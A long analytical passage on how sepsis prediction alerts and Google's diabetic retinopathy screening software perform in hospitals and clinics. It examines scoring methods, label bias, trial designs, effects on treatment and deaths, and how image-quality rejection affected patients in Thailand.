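The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, although it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. This may be partly because SEP-1 places the onset of sepsis latest, so more test results and vital signs can enter the record before the researchers stop counting scores. Precision averaged over all thresholds was instead highest on Sepsis-3 (0.24), followed by SEP-1 (0.16) and the Adult Sepsis Event (0.11). More patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert is more likely to be correct.

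Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09. Comparing version 1's AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan with version 2's 0.89 at Mass General Brigham therefore overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring both versions on the same patients against the same definition, though Epic had used that definition to train version 2.

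### Counting hospital stays or counting predictions

The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a three-day stay produces nearly 300 scores. Researchers have two main ways of deciding how many were right.

In encounter-level scoring, each hospital stay counts once. The researchers discard scores from after sepsis began, take the highest remaining score and check whether the patient developed sepsis. In prediction-level scoring, each prediction counts separately. The researchers choose a time horizon, such as eight hours, and check whether sepsis began within that time after the prediction. This changes the meaning of the AUROC. For a similar kind of score, *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* defines it as the probability that a random observation followed by the event within the horizon has a higher score than a random observation not followed by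 it.

Two hypothetical patients are each scored once an hour, and the alert threshold is 25. The first develops sepsis at hour 20, after scoring above 25 at hours 1 to 4 and again at hours 17 to 19. The second never develops sepsis but scores above 25 at hours 1 to 6.

| | Encounter level | Prediction level, 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1 | 3 |
| False alerts | 1 | 10 |
| PPV | 50% | 23% |
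| Sensitivity | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

At the prediction level, the first patient's four early alerts count as false because sepsis was more than eight hours away. The model also gave no alert in five of the eight hours when an alert would have been correct.

Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals, with version 2 running silently and the threshold at 25. At the encounter level, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. For the prediction-level test, at each hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

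Tuttle and colleagues argue that encounter-level scoring makes a model look better than it is. Their version used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, so false alerts from earlier in the stay didn't count. The model also had little time to wrongly flag most patients without sepsis, who stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for septic patients. But one part of the method makes the model look worse, because a patient without sepsis who stays for a week has the whole week to reach a high score.

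Other researchers obtained higher prediction-level AUROCs. Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon, and Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon. The Tufts figure is an average of separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. High scores and new sepsis cases were both most common early in the stay. Pooling all hours raises the AUROC because of this pattern, which probably explains part of the difference.

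The studies agree more closely on false alerts. With a 12-hour horizon, the positive predictive value at the four sites was 3% to 5%. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce this burden. When Wong and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the number of alerts fell substantially but the PPV stayed low. In the Tufts data, the same rule cut the prediction-level AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have been timely.

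Encounter-level results suit decisions that staff make once per stay, such as whether to put a patient on a sepsis watchlist. Prediction-level results are more relevant to alerts that interrupt a nurse, who has to judge each one when it appears.

### Alerts that change the labels

Staff at the four sites could see version 2's alerts during the study, which may have affected the labels. Suppose a patient has a fever and worsening kidney function, and an alert leads the doctor to order a blood culture and start antibiotics. The patient now meets the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the alert counts as correct. Without the alert, the doctor might have done neither, and the same score would have counted as a false alarm.

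Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they give two reasons to think the effect was limited. The share of patients with sepsis stayed in line with earlier rates at every site, and the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts, so their routine changed only in which model triggered them. The researchers would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

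These reasons are only partly convincing. The sites already had version 1's alerts before the switch, so the earlier rates probably don't show how often doctors would have diagnosed sepsis without alerts. The total could also stay stable while the label shifts to different patients. If doctors began ordering more cultures and antibiotics for patients whom version 2 flagged, and fewer for those whom only version 1 would have flagged, the labels would favor version 2 in the comparison.

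The silent trials at Mass General Brigham and Tufts are better evidence of version 2's accuracy, because the model could not influence the labels there. Their encounter-level AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 are within the range from the four sites, so altered labels probably account for little of version 2's measured accuracy.

Live alerts can also make a good model look worse than it is. If a doctor treats a flagged patient early enough to prevent organ dysfunction, the patient never meets the sepsis criteria and the alert counts as false. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. As they made treatment more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell substantially, although the model had not changed. Successful prevention also weakens the argument from stable sepsis rates, because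 prevented cases could offset extra diagnoses.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates what the PPV would have been without the alerts:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in the outcome rate caused by the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 10 of those flagged develop the condition, and treatment after an alert prevents five more cases. The observed PPV is 10%. The prevented cases lower the outcome rate among all 1,000 patients by 0.5 percentage points. Dividing this by the flagged share of 10% gives 5 points, which are added to the observed PPV for a corrected PPV of 15%. Estimating how many cases treatment prevented is difficult because it requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who becomes ill. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or encounter, so it does not yet suit a score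 that the software recalculates every 15 minutes.

Retraining can carry these distortions into the next model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that when a hospital already uses a predictive model, a new model trained on its records estimates patients' risk with the old model's effects on care included. If early alerts have kept a certain kind of patient well, the new model may rate similar patients as low-risk and stop flagging them. One remedy is to hide the predictions for a group of patients and retrain on their records, but those patients lose any benefit from the predictions. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) leaves open whether further retraining can compensate for this problem.

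### Local training and deaths

Epic changed the algorithm, the label and the training data together, so it is unclear how much local training contributed to version 2's better results. All four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues had trained their own copies, and the researchers say they cannot comment on the model without local training.

Tuttle and colleagues tested a copy that had not been trained on local data, which Epic calls the global version. Its encounter-level AUROC of 0.86 is near the middle of the range for the locally trained copies, which suggests that the new algorithm and label account for much of the improvement. The evidence is weak because the patients and scoring rules differed, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that training on their own hospitals' data would have raised the accuracy. A hospital could measure the effect of local training by running both kinds of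 copy on the same patients, but none of these three studies did so.

The three studies also do not show whether version 2 reduces deaths. The trials at Mass General Brigham and Tufts were silent, meaning clinicians did not see the alerts, so the model could not have affected anyone's survival. Clinicians at the other four sites saw alerts, but Wong and colleagues had no comparison group of patients treated without alerts.

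## Sepsis alerts built into hospital routines: effects on treatment and deaths

An alert helps a patient only if someone sees it in time and changes the treatment for the better. AUROC and PPV don't measure any of this, and few researchers have measured it directly. Of the 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), only three measured effects on treatment or patients.

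### Epic's alert in a randomized trial

MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a randomized test of Epic's alert in its emergency department. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues report in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* that the test compared standard care with standard care plus the alert, which appeared as a flag in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. The alerts must have come from version 1, the model that did badly in Michigan, because Tarabichi presented the project to Ohio hospitals before Epic released version 2 (*Surviving sepsis, with help from an EHR-integrated early warning system*, 2021).

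The alert sped up treatment. The 285 septic patients in the alert group waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, compared with 3.0 hours for the 313 in standard care, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). Over the 28-day follow-up, the alert group also had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for standard care.

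That second measure combines deaths with time spent in hospital. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but Hospital Healthcare notes that neither hospital deaths (p = 0.086) nor length of stay (p = 0.124) differed significantly on its own. The trial was too small to establish whether the alerts affected deaths. If 10% of septic patients normally die, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 8%.

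The model can help patients despite its weak external validations. Septic patients whom it misses still get the usual care, so they are no worse off unless staff treat the lack of an alert as reassurance. Late alerts can also be useful, because an hour or more may pass between a doctor's order for a blood culture and the first dose of an antibiotic. A pharmacist alerted during that time can help get the drug to the bedside.

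Random assignment makes this good evidence that the alert and the pharmacists' involvement together sped up treatment in one emergency department. Because the same patients got both, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

### TREWS and the problem with prompt answers

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning alert that Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opens the alert in the patient's record, reviews the model's analysis and enters whether the patient has sepsis. Between April 2018 and March 2020, staff entered an answer for 89% of flagged patients and judged that 38% of those patients had sepsis.

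The main outcome study, published by Adams and colleagues in 2022, followed 590,736 patients and analyzed 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients in that study had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a provider confirmed the alert. The study compared patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours with the rest. As Papareddy and colleagues point out, it had no control group without TREWS.

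This design can make an alert look beneficial when it is not, because the patients whose alerts get prompt answers may already be more likely to survive. Suppose the system flags 1,000 septic patients and prompt confirmation makes no difference to anyone's survival. Half have a fever and an obvious infection, and 10% of them die. The other half have several serious problems that obscure the sepsis, and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts in the obvious cases and 40% in the complicated ones.

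| | Obvious cases | Complicated cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 40 deaths among 400 | 40 deaths among 200 | 80 deaths among 600 (13.3%) |
| Not confirmed promptly | 10 deaths among 100 | 60 deaths among 300 | 70 deaths among 400 (17.5%) |

The group whose alerts were confirmed promptly has a death rate about four percentage points lower, even though the alert prevented no deaths. Researchers can adjust for differences between the groups only if the hospital recorded them.

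There are signs of this pattern at Johns Hopkins. Providers were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. They were also less likely to respond promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, so patients whose alerts were answered late may have been treated by busier staff.

Research on the sepsis bundle, a standard set of tests and treatments that hospitals try to complete quickly, has the same problem. In a study described in CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, 11.9% of patients who received the full bundle on time died, compared with 16.1% of the others. The others were less likely to have a fever and more likely to be confused or have another acute illness. After the researchers adjusted for age, existing illnesses and similar factors, the difference in deaths was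 no longer statistically significant.

The TREWS results are therefore much better evidence that staff used the alert than that it saved lives. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) overstates the evidence by calling the work a trial that showed reduced mortality, since nobody assigned patients or hospitals to go without the system.

### COMPOSER: before and after a nurse alert

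COMPOSER is a neural network that makes hourly estimates of the risk that a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. In earlier tests, its AUROC in emergency departments was about 0.94. If a patient's data differ too much from the training cases, the software labels the case indeterminate instead of raising an alert.

UC San Diego Health introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022, after a silent trial in which physicians reviewed the alerts and the team adjusted the model. The hospitals sent the alerts to nurses because emergency doctors may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and open each chart less often than nurses do. When a nurse opens a flagged patient's chart, a pop-up gives the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.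 Nurses chose to notify a doctor for about 55% of alerts and closed only 5.9% without answering. The average nurse received 1.65 alerts a month.

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the sepsis alert's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Completion of the sepsis bundle rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. Hospital deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

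The study's headline result is a larger drop of 1.9 points, or 22 lives saved in five months. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the months before the launch and used it to forecast the death rate without COMPOSER, adjusting for the season, Covid-19, patient numbers and how ill the patients were. The forecast was 11.4%, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from a prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen, and the actual rate was only just below the interval.

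The study's definition of sepsis may also have made the alert look more effective than it was. Patients counted as septic only if they had a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics and organ dysfunction. If the alert led doctors to test and treat more patients with mild illness, it would have added likely survivors to the septic group and lowered the death rate without saving anyone. The study's figures work out to about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. The rise in septic patients may have another cause, since the period after the launch ran from December to April. Patients' organ function scores at onset were also about the same in both periods, which suggests that they were not less ill after the launch. But the study had no comparison hospital, so it cannot rule out that the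 alert lowered the death rate by adding milder cases.

Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics explain the fall in deaths. Their model estimates that a typical 80-year-old man would get antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse suspected no infection. This comparison has the same flaw as the TREWS one. A nurse is more likely to call a doctor about a patient who is obviously infected, and the doctor would probably have treated that patient sooner anyway.

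Bundle completion rose at both hospitals, but deaths fell significantly only at the one that mainly serves poorer patients. The study covered only five months after the launch, so this difference may be due to chance.

### The Saudi trial: a simple score on 45 wards

The largest of these randomized tests used no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert based on qSOFA, a score that counts three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of these signs within 12 hours.

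According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. The hospitals also taught ward staff how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all 45 wards, across five hospitals, began with the alert running but hidden. The researchers then made alerts visible in five more wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them. This gives a real comparison group, but most patients without visible alerts came early in the trial and most with them came late. Because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, more of the later patients had Covid-19 (11.8% against 5.2%).

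Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 admissions. The ratios below adjust for time period and differences between wards. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with visible alerts.

| | Visible alert | Hidden alert | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
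| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| Emergency call for a possible cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |

The raw death rate is slightly higher with visible alerts, but the adjusted risk of death is 15% lower, equivalent by the trial's estimate to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened. In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician dismisses the benefit as minuscule, mistakenly citing a raw reduction of 0.1 points. A reader replying there makes the better statistical argument that the adjusted figure is the right one in a stepped-wedge trial, because the raw figure ignores the change in patients over time.

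The adjustment may still be wrong, because the pandemic made it hard to account for how patients and treatments changed between 2019 and 2021. If it captured those changes only partly, the true effect could be larger or smaller than 15%. The physician is also right that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 20 counted as a survivor.

Staff responded to the visible alerts. Among patients with a visible alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those whose alerts were hidden. More of them also received new antibiotics during their stay (80.8% against 72.2%), which may help explain the extra *C. difficile* infections, since antibiotics can cause them. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that the rise in emergency calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests. The possible harms matter because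 alerts expose many people without sepsis to extra treatment. The San Diego researchers did not measure effects on these patients.

### How much accuracy and workflow each contribute

The Saudi and MetroHealth results show that an alert can change treatment without being especially accurate. High accuracy, meanwhile, is no guarantee of a large effect. In a randomized trial at a Thai hospital, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the model had an AUROC of 0.93, but the alert cut the median time to antibiotics by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. MetroHealth gained about 42 minutes with a model that had generally done worse in outside tests. The Thai hospital was already treating patients quickly, so even a perfect alert could have saved little time. (It did reduce the number of slow cases: the share of patients treated within an hour rose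 from 60.1% to 68.4%.)

Accuracy still matters because false alerts add to staff's work. Nurses in San Diego received few alerts and answered nearly all of them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary credits much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but cautions that TREWS and the Epic model also differ in their training data, prediction targets and institutional support.

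Evidence about a model's accuracy can arrive before evidence about its effect on care, as happened with Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University Hospital. A team from several professions designed a workflow for it in 2016, before it was introduced in the emergency department. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a 2025 external validation in which Valan and colleagues tested the model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in another health system, Summa Health. Such a test does not measure treatment or survival. When Boussina and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2024, they knew of no published results on patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch.

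Pooling studies does not separate the two contributions either. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combines 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but that average mixes different models and workflows, and any bias in the original studies carries over.

The best evidence that alerts speed up treatment comes from the randomized trials, and in all of them staff were expected to act on the alert. The evidence on deaths is weaker and rests mainly on the adjusted Saudi result. A hospital could measure the effect of accuracy by randomly assigning patients to alerts from a better or a worse model, with the same staff responding in the same way. It could measure the effect of workflow by keeping the same model and changing who receives the alert, for example by notifying pharmacists for only half the patients. None of these studies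 made either comparison.

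## Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small blood vessels caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness, but early treatment can often save a patient's sight. Screening programs photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer anyone with signs of serious disease to a specialist. Google developed a neural network to grade these photographs and tested it first on stored images from Thailand, then in Thai clinics. The software stayed accurate in the clinics, but it rejected many photographs as too poor to grade, and the clinics at first sent patients whose photographs were rejected to a specialist elsewhere.

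Thailand has few people who can do this grading. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, count 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practice. A national program that began in 2013 aimed to screen 60% of diabetic patients, but by 2019 it had never screened half of them in a year, partly because it lacked trained graders.

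### Accuracy on stored photographs

In 2016, an early version of the network had an AUROC of 0.991 on a test set of retinal photographs, according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*. Google's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* describes how the company later refined the labels. A five-point severity scale replaced a two-way classification, and retina specialists debated disputed photographs until they agreed on a grade.

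The Thai test was an external validation on 29,943 photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of the country's health regions. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues compared the software with the nurses, technicians and ophthalmologists who normally graded photographs in each region. The table shows how well the software and the graders identified photographs with at least moderate retinopathy, the study's threshold for referral.

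| | Software | Regional graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 73% |
| Specificity | 96% | 98% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 86% | 61% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 93% | 96% |

The adjusted figures are more realistic because the main analysis generally assumed that the software and the regional grader were right when they agreed. A panel of specialists set the correct grade mainly for photographs on which the two disagreed. The panel then checked a random 5% of the agreed cases and overruled both in 3.8% of those. When the researchers applied that error rate to the remaining photographs, both sensitivities fell by more than 10 points, but the software still caught far more disease than the graders did. Its sensitivity also varied less across regions, ranging from 89% to 99% before adjustment, compared with 41% to 91% for the graders.

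All these results are for 25,326 "gradable" photographs. The researchers left out 4,595 photographs, or 15% of the total, that a regional grader, the software or both had judged too poor to grade for retinopathy. They also excluded photographs that showed other retinal diseases, and they acknowledge that both exclusions may have inflated the software's performance. A blurred photograph can come from an eye with advanced disease. If it is excluded, it can't count as a missed case, but in a clinic someone still has to decide what to do next for that patient.

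The researchers showed the panel a sample of photographs on which the software and the regional grader disagreed about whether the image was good enough to grade for retinopathy. The panel sided with the software 71% of the time. This result and the main accuracy result both suggested that the software was ready to try on live patients.

### Eleven clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses began using the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients.

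Before the clinics had the software, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and made a first assessment. Most nurses felt they could tell whether disease was present but not how severe it was, so an ophthalmologist, usually off site, decided whether to refer the patient. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got answers one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had a recommendation within days. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the whole process could take up to 10 weeks.

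The software could in principle return a grade in less than 10 minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic. Some nurses also expected to improve their own grading by comparing it with the software's. Several told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their assessments, and they hoped a matching result from the software would help prove those assessments right.

The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs without grading them. Its developers had set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality, and nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Clinics told the affected patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a rejected photograph, and they were especially frustrated when they could see no sign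 of disease in the photograph.

Slow internet connections caused further delays because clinics had to send each photograph to the remote computers that ran the software. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in two hours. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

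NZ Optics reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time and money patients would spend travelling for a referral. If most of these patients lived far from a specialist, the study would underrepresent the people remote screening was meant to help.

When the software did return a grade, nurses could identify a patient with disease immediately and arrange a referral sooner. Emma Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede said that patients cared more about their experience at the clinic than about whether a person or a computer read their photographs.

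### How many photographs the software rejected

Press accounts of the fieldwork report that the software rejected more than 20% of photographs, while Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39%. Both can be right if the first figure pools all the clinics and the range gives the lowest and highest rates among them. For example, if the software rejected 8% of 600 photographs at one clinic and 39% of 400 at another, it would have rejected 204 of 1,000 overall, or 20.4%.

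Retinal Physician cites the later prospective study as the source of its range but does not explain what varied. Differences between clinics probably explain it, because Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, notes that lighting varied among clinics and affected the photographs. If so, the pooled figure would have been a poor guide for any one clinic, since losses with the same software would range from about one photograph in 12 at one clinic to two in five at another.

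### The quality threshold as a design choice

Software that grades photographs needs a rule for poor ones. Rejecting them protects patients from a false all-clear. It also keeps the software's measured accuracy from falling, because a rejected photograph never counts as a wrong grade. But the burden falls on the patient if a rejection means a trip to a specialist.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that needs a referral. One patient in five has a poor photograph, and disease is equally common in patients with poor and clear photographs. The software has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on clear photographs, but a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% on poor ones. The clinic can let the software grade every photograph, refer everyone with a poor photograph, or ask a remote specialist to look at the poor photographs. The specialist would correctly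 clear 140 of the 200 patients with poor photographs and refer the other 60.

| Rule for poor photographs | Reported sensitivity | Reported specificity | Patients referred | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software grades them | 90% | 92% | 162 | 10 |
| The clinic refers every patient | 95% | 95% | 312 | 4 |
| A remote specialist reads them | 95% | 95% | 172 | 4 |

Referring everyone with a poor photograph finds six more cases than grading those photographs, but it sends 150 more people to a specialist. The software's reported accuracy is higher under the last two rules only because it is measured on clear photographs alone. Those two rules have the same reported sensitivity and specificity, even though one refers nearly twice as many patients as the other.

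The Thai researchers moved from the second rule to something like the third. Beede reports that they changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether to refer the patient. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, but it also used specialists' time, which the software was supposed to save.

Lowering the image-quality threshold is also risky, because a poor photograph can be a sign of disease. A community health center in Moga, India, tried software with a very permissive rule, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025). Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts, a clouding of the lens that can need treatment. The software accepted all but four eyes. This spared patients trips for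 bad photographs, but a clinic relying on the software alone could have sent people with cataracts home without a referral.

Software can also grade photographs badly when they differ from those it was trained on. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested a Singaporean system on photographs that field workers in India took with handheld cameras, without dilating the pupils. The system had been developed on hospital photographs of eyes with dilated pupils. It correctly identified 63% of the eyes with referable disease, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged had it. Google's strict threshold may have prevented similar errors in Thailand.

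Poor photographs sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, researchers in Dominica ran a system on every photograph, whatever its quality. Its sensitivity was 77.5% when they counted patients with ungradable photographs and 80.4% when they left them out. They argue that a screening program should count these patients because each will need to see an ophthalmologist.

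Referrals also help only the patients who attend them. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening at the point of care* (2024) found that only 29% of patients referred to a retina specialist by one program went to the appointment. Any rule that refers more people therefore finds fewer extra cases than the number of referrals suggests.

### The prospective study

The fieldwork took place alongside a larger study of the software's accuracy in live use. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its grade and referral recommendation immediately, and regional retina specialists then read every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists supplied the answers against which the software was judged.

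The main target was vision-threatening disease, meaning either diabetic macular edema (swelling in the center of the retina) or one of the two most severe grades of retinopathy.

| | Software | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The software's higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the differences in accuracy and specificity were not. On the stored photographs, its sensitivity for the same kind of disease had been 93.6% and its specificity 98.2%. Both measures were only two or three points lower in live patients, although the earlier figures are per photograph and the later ones per patient.

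The PPV may be lower in routine screening. The PPV, sensitivity and specificity together imply that about 16% of the patients in the sample had vision-threatening disease. If the prevalence were 8%, the same software would have a PPV of about 63%.

In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular edema, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so the total includes people with no finding of retinal disease. Referring nearly one patient in three puts a heavy load on a country with 200 retina specialists, even if many of the referrals were justified.

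These results are compatible with the problems in the 11 clinics because the two studies measured different things. If 100 patients come for screening and the software rejects the photographs of 20, it can still grade 76 of the other 80 correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. The prospective study's specificity of 95.4% means that few negative cases counted as false alarms, so most rejected photographs cannot have been among them. The gap in the clinics was in the workflow, and the grades that patients did receive were almost as accurate as in testing.

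*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter to AI developers about the fieldwork, concludes that the technology was not yet working well in production. That fairly describes the service in the clinics then, but better grading would have done little to improve it. Brighter rooms, faster connections and a different rule for rejected photographs would have helped more.

The prospective study also left the software's benefits largely unmeasured. Yuan and Lee's (2022) accompanying commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, calls the expected gains in attendance and specialists' time "implied but unproven". Specialists read every image, so the study could not show that the software reduced their work. Yuan and Lee add that the Thai program's usual graders are not retina specialists, so using them for the second check would be cheaper but might reduce specificity.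 They also warn that referred patients may find no specialist care available.

### Other systems and better photographs

Other products of this kind may not work as well as Google's did in Thailand. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven were in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval. The researchers invited 23 companies, but only five took part. Google was invited and did not take part. The researchers agreed to keep each algorithm's identity secret.

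The algorithms had to grade every patient, whatever the image quality, and refer anyone with retinopathy of any severity or with unreadable images. Measured against the veterans' original grades, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. Specialists then regraded a sample of 735 screening visits as a better reference. On that sample, only one algorithm matched the human graders on both measures. Two others detected more disease but raised more false alarms. The worst algorithm missed about a quarter of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, while the human graders missed none in gradable images.

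Lee and colleagues suggest that the algorithms did worse than in earlier studies partly because many of those studies had removed poor-quality images. The referral threshold may also have contributed, since even mild disease, which can be a single tiny spot on the retina, counted as a case. Three of the seven algorithms were about as sensitive as the human graders when they only had to find moderate or worse disease in gradable images.

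The two sites also showed that clinics can improve photograph quality. In Seattle, 16.2% of visits produced ungradable images, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta. Atlanta's staff routinely used drops to widen patients' pupils, trained their technicians extensively and retook poor photographs. The patients at the two sites also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to these practices. But even half as large a reduction in Thailand would have spared many patients a second trip.

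A later test in England gave better results. According to Retinal Physician, researchers ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits from northeast London, where the national program dilates patients' pupils. The systems caught 95.8% to 99.5% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, compared with 96.4% for the first human graders. Their false alarm rates varied much more, from 4.3% to 61.4% of patients without retinopathy.

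The English researchers evaluated an arrangement in which every flagged case goes to a human grader first. A false alarm there takes up a few minutes of the grader's time, and the patient may never hear of it. In a clinic that refers patients directly, the same error can make a patient miss a day's work. A hospital or health ministry comparing products therefore needs to know who handles flagged and rejected cases before it can decide which error rates are acceptable.

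### Google's lessons and the wider rollout

Google drew similar conclusions from its work in India and Thailand. *Lessons learned from translating AI from development to deployment in healthcare* (Widner et al., 2023) sets them out, and Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* summarizes them. Training data should reflect the quality of the photographs real clinics take, and more data cannot make up for data of the wrong kind. Google also found that introducing the software sometimes forced clinics to change how they scheduled and educated patients, and it recommends monitoring accuracy after launch because patients and conditions can change.

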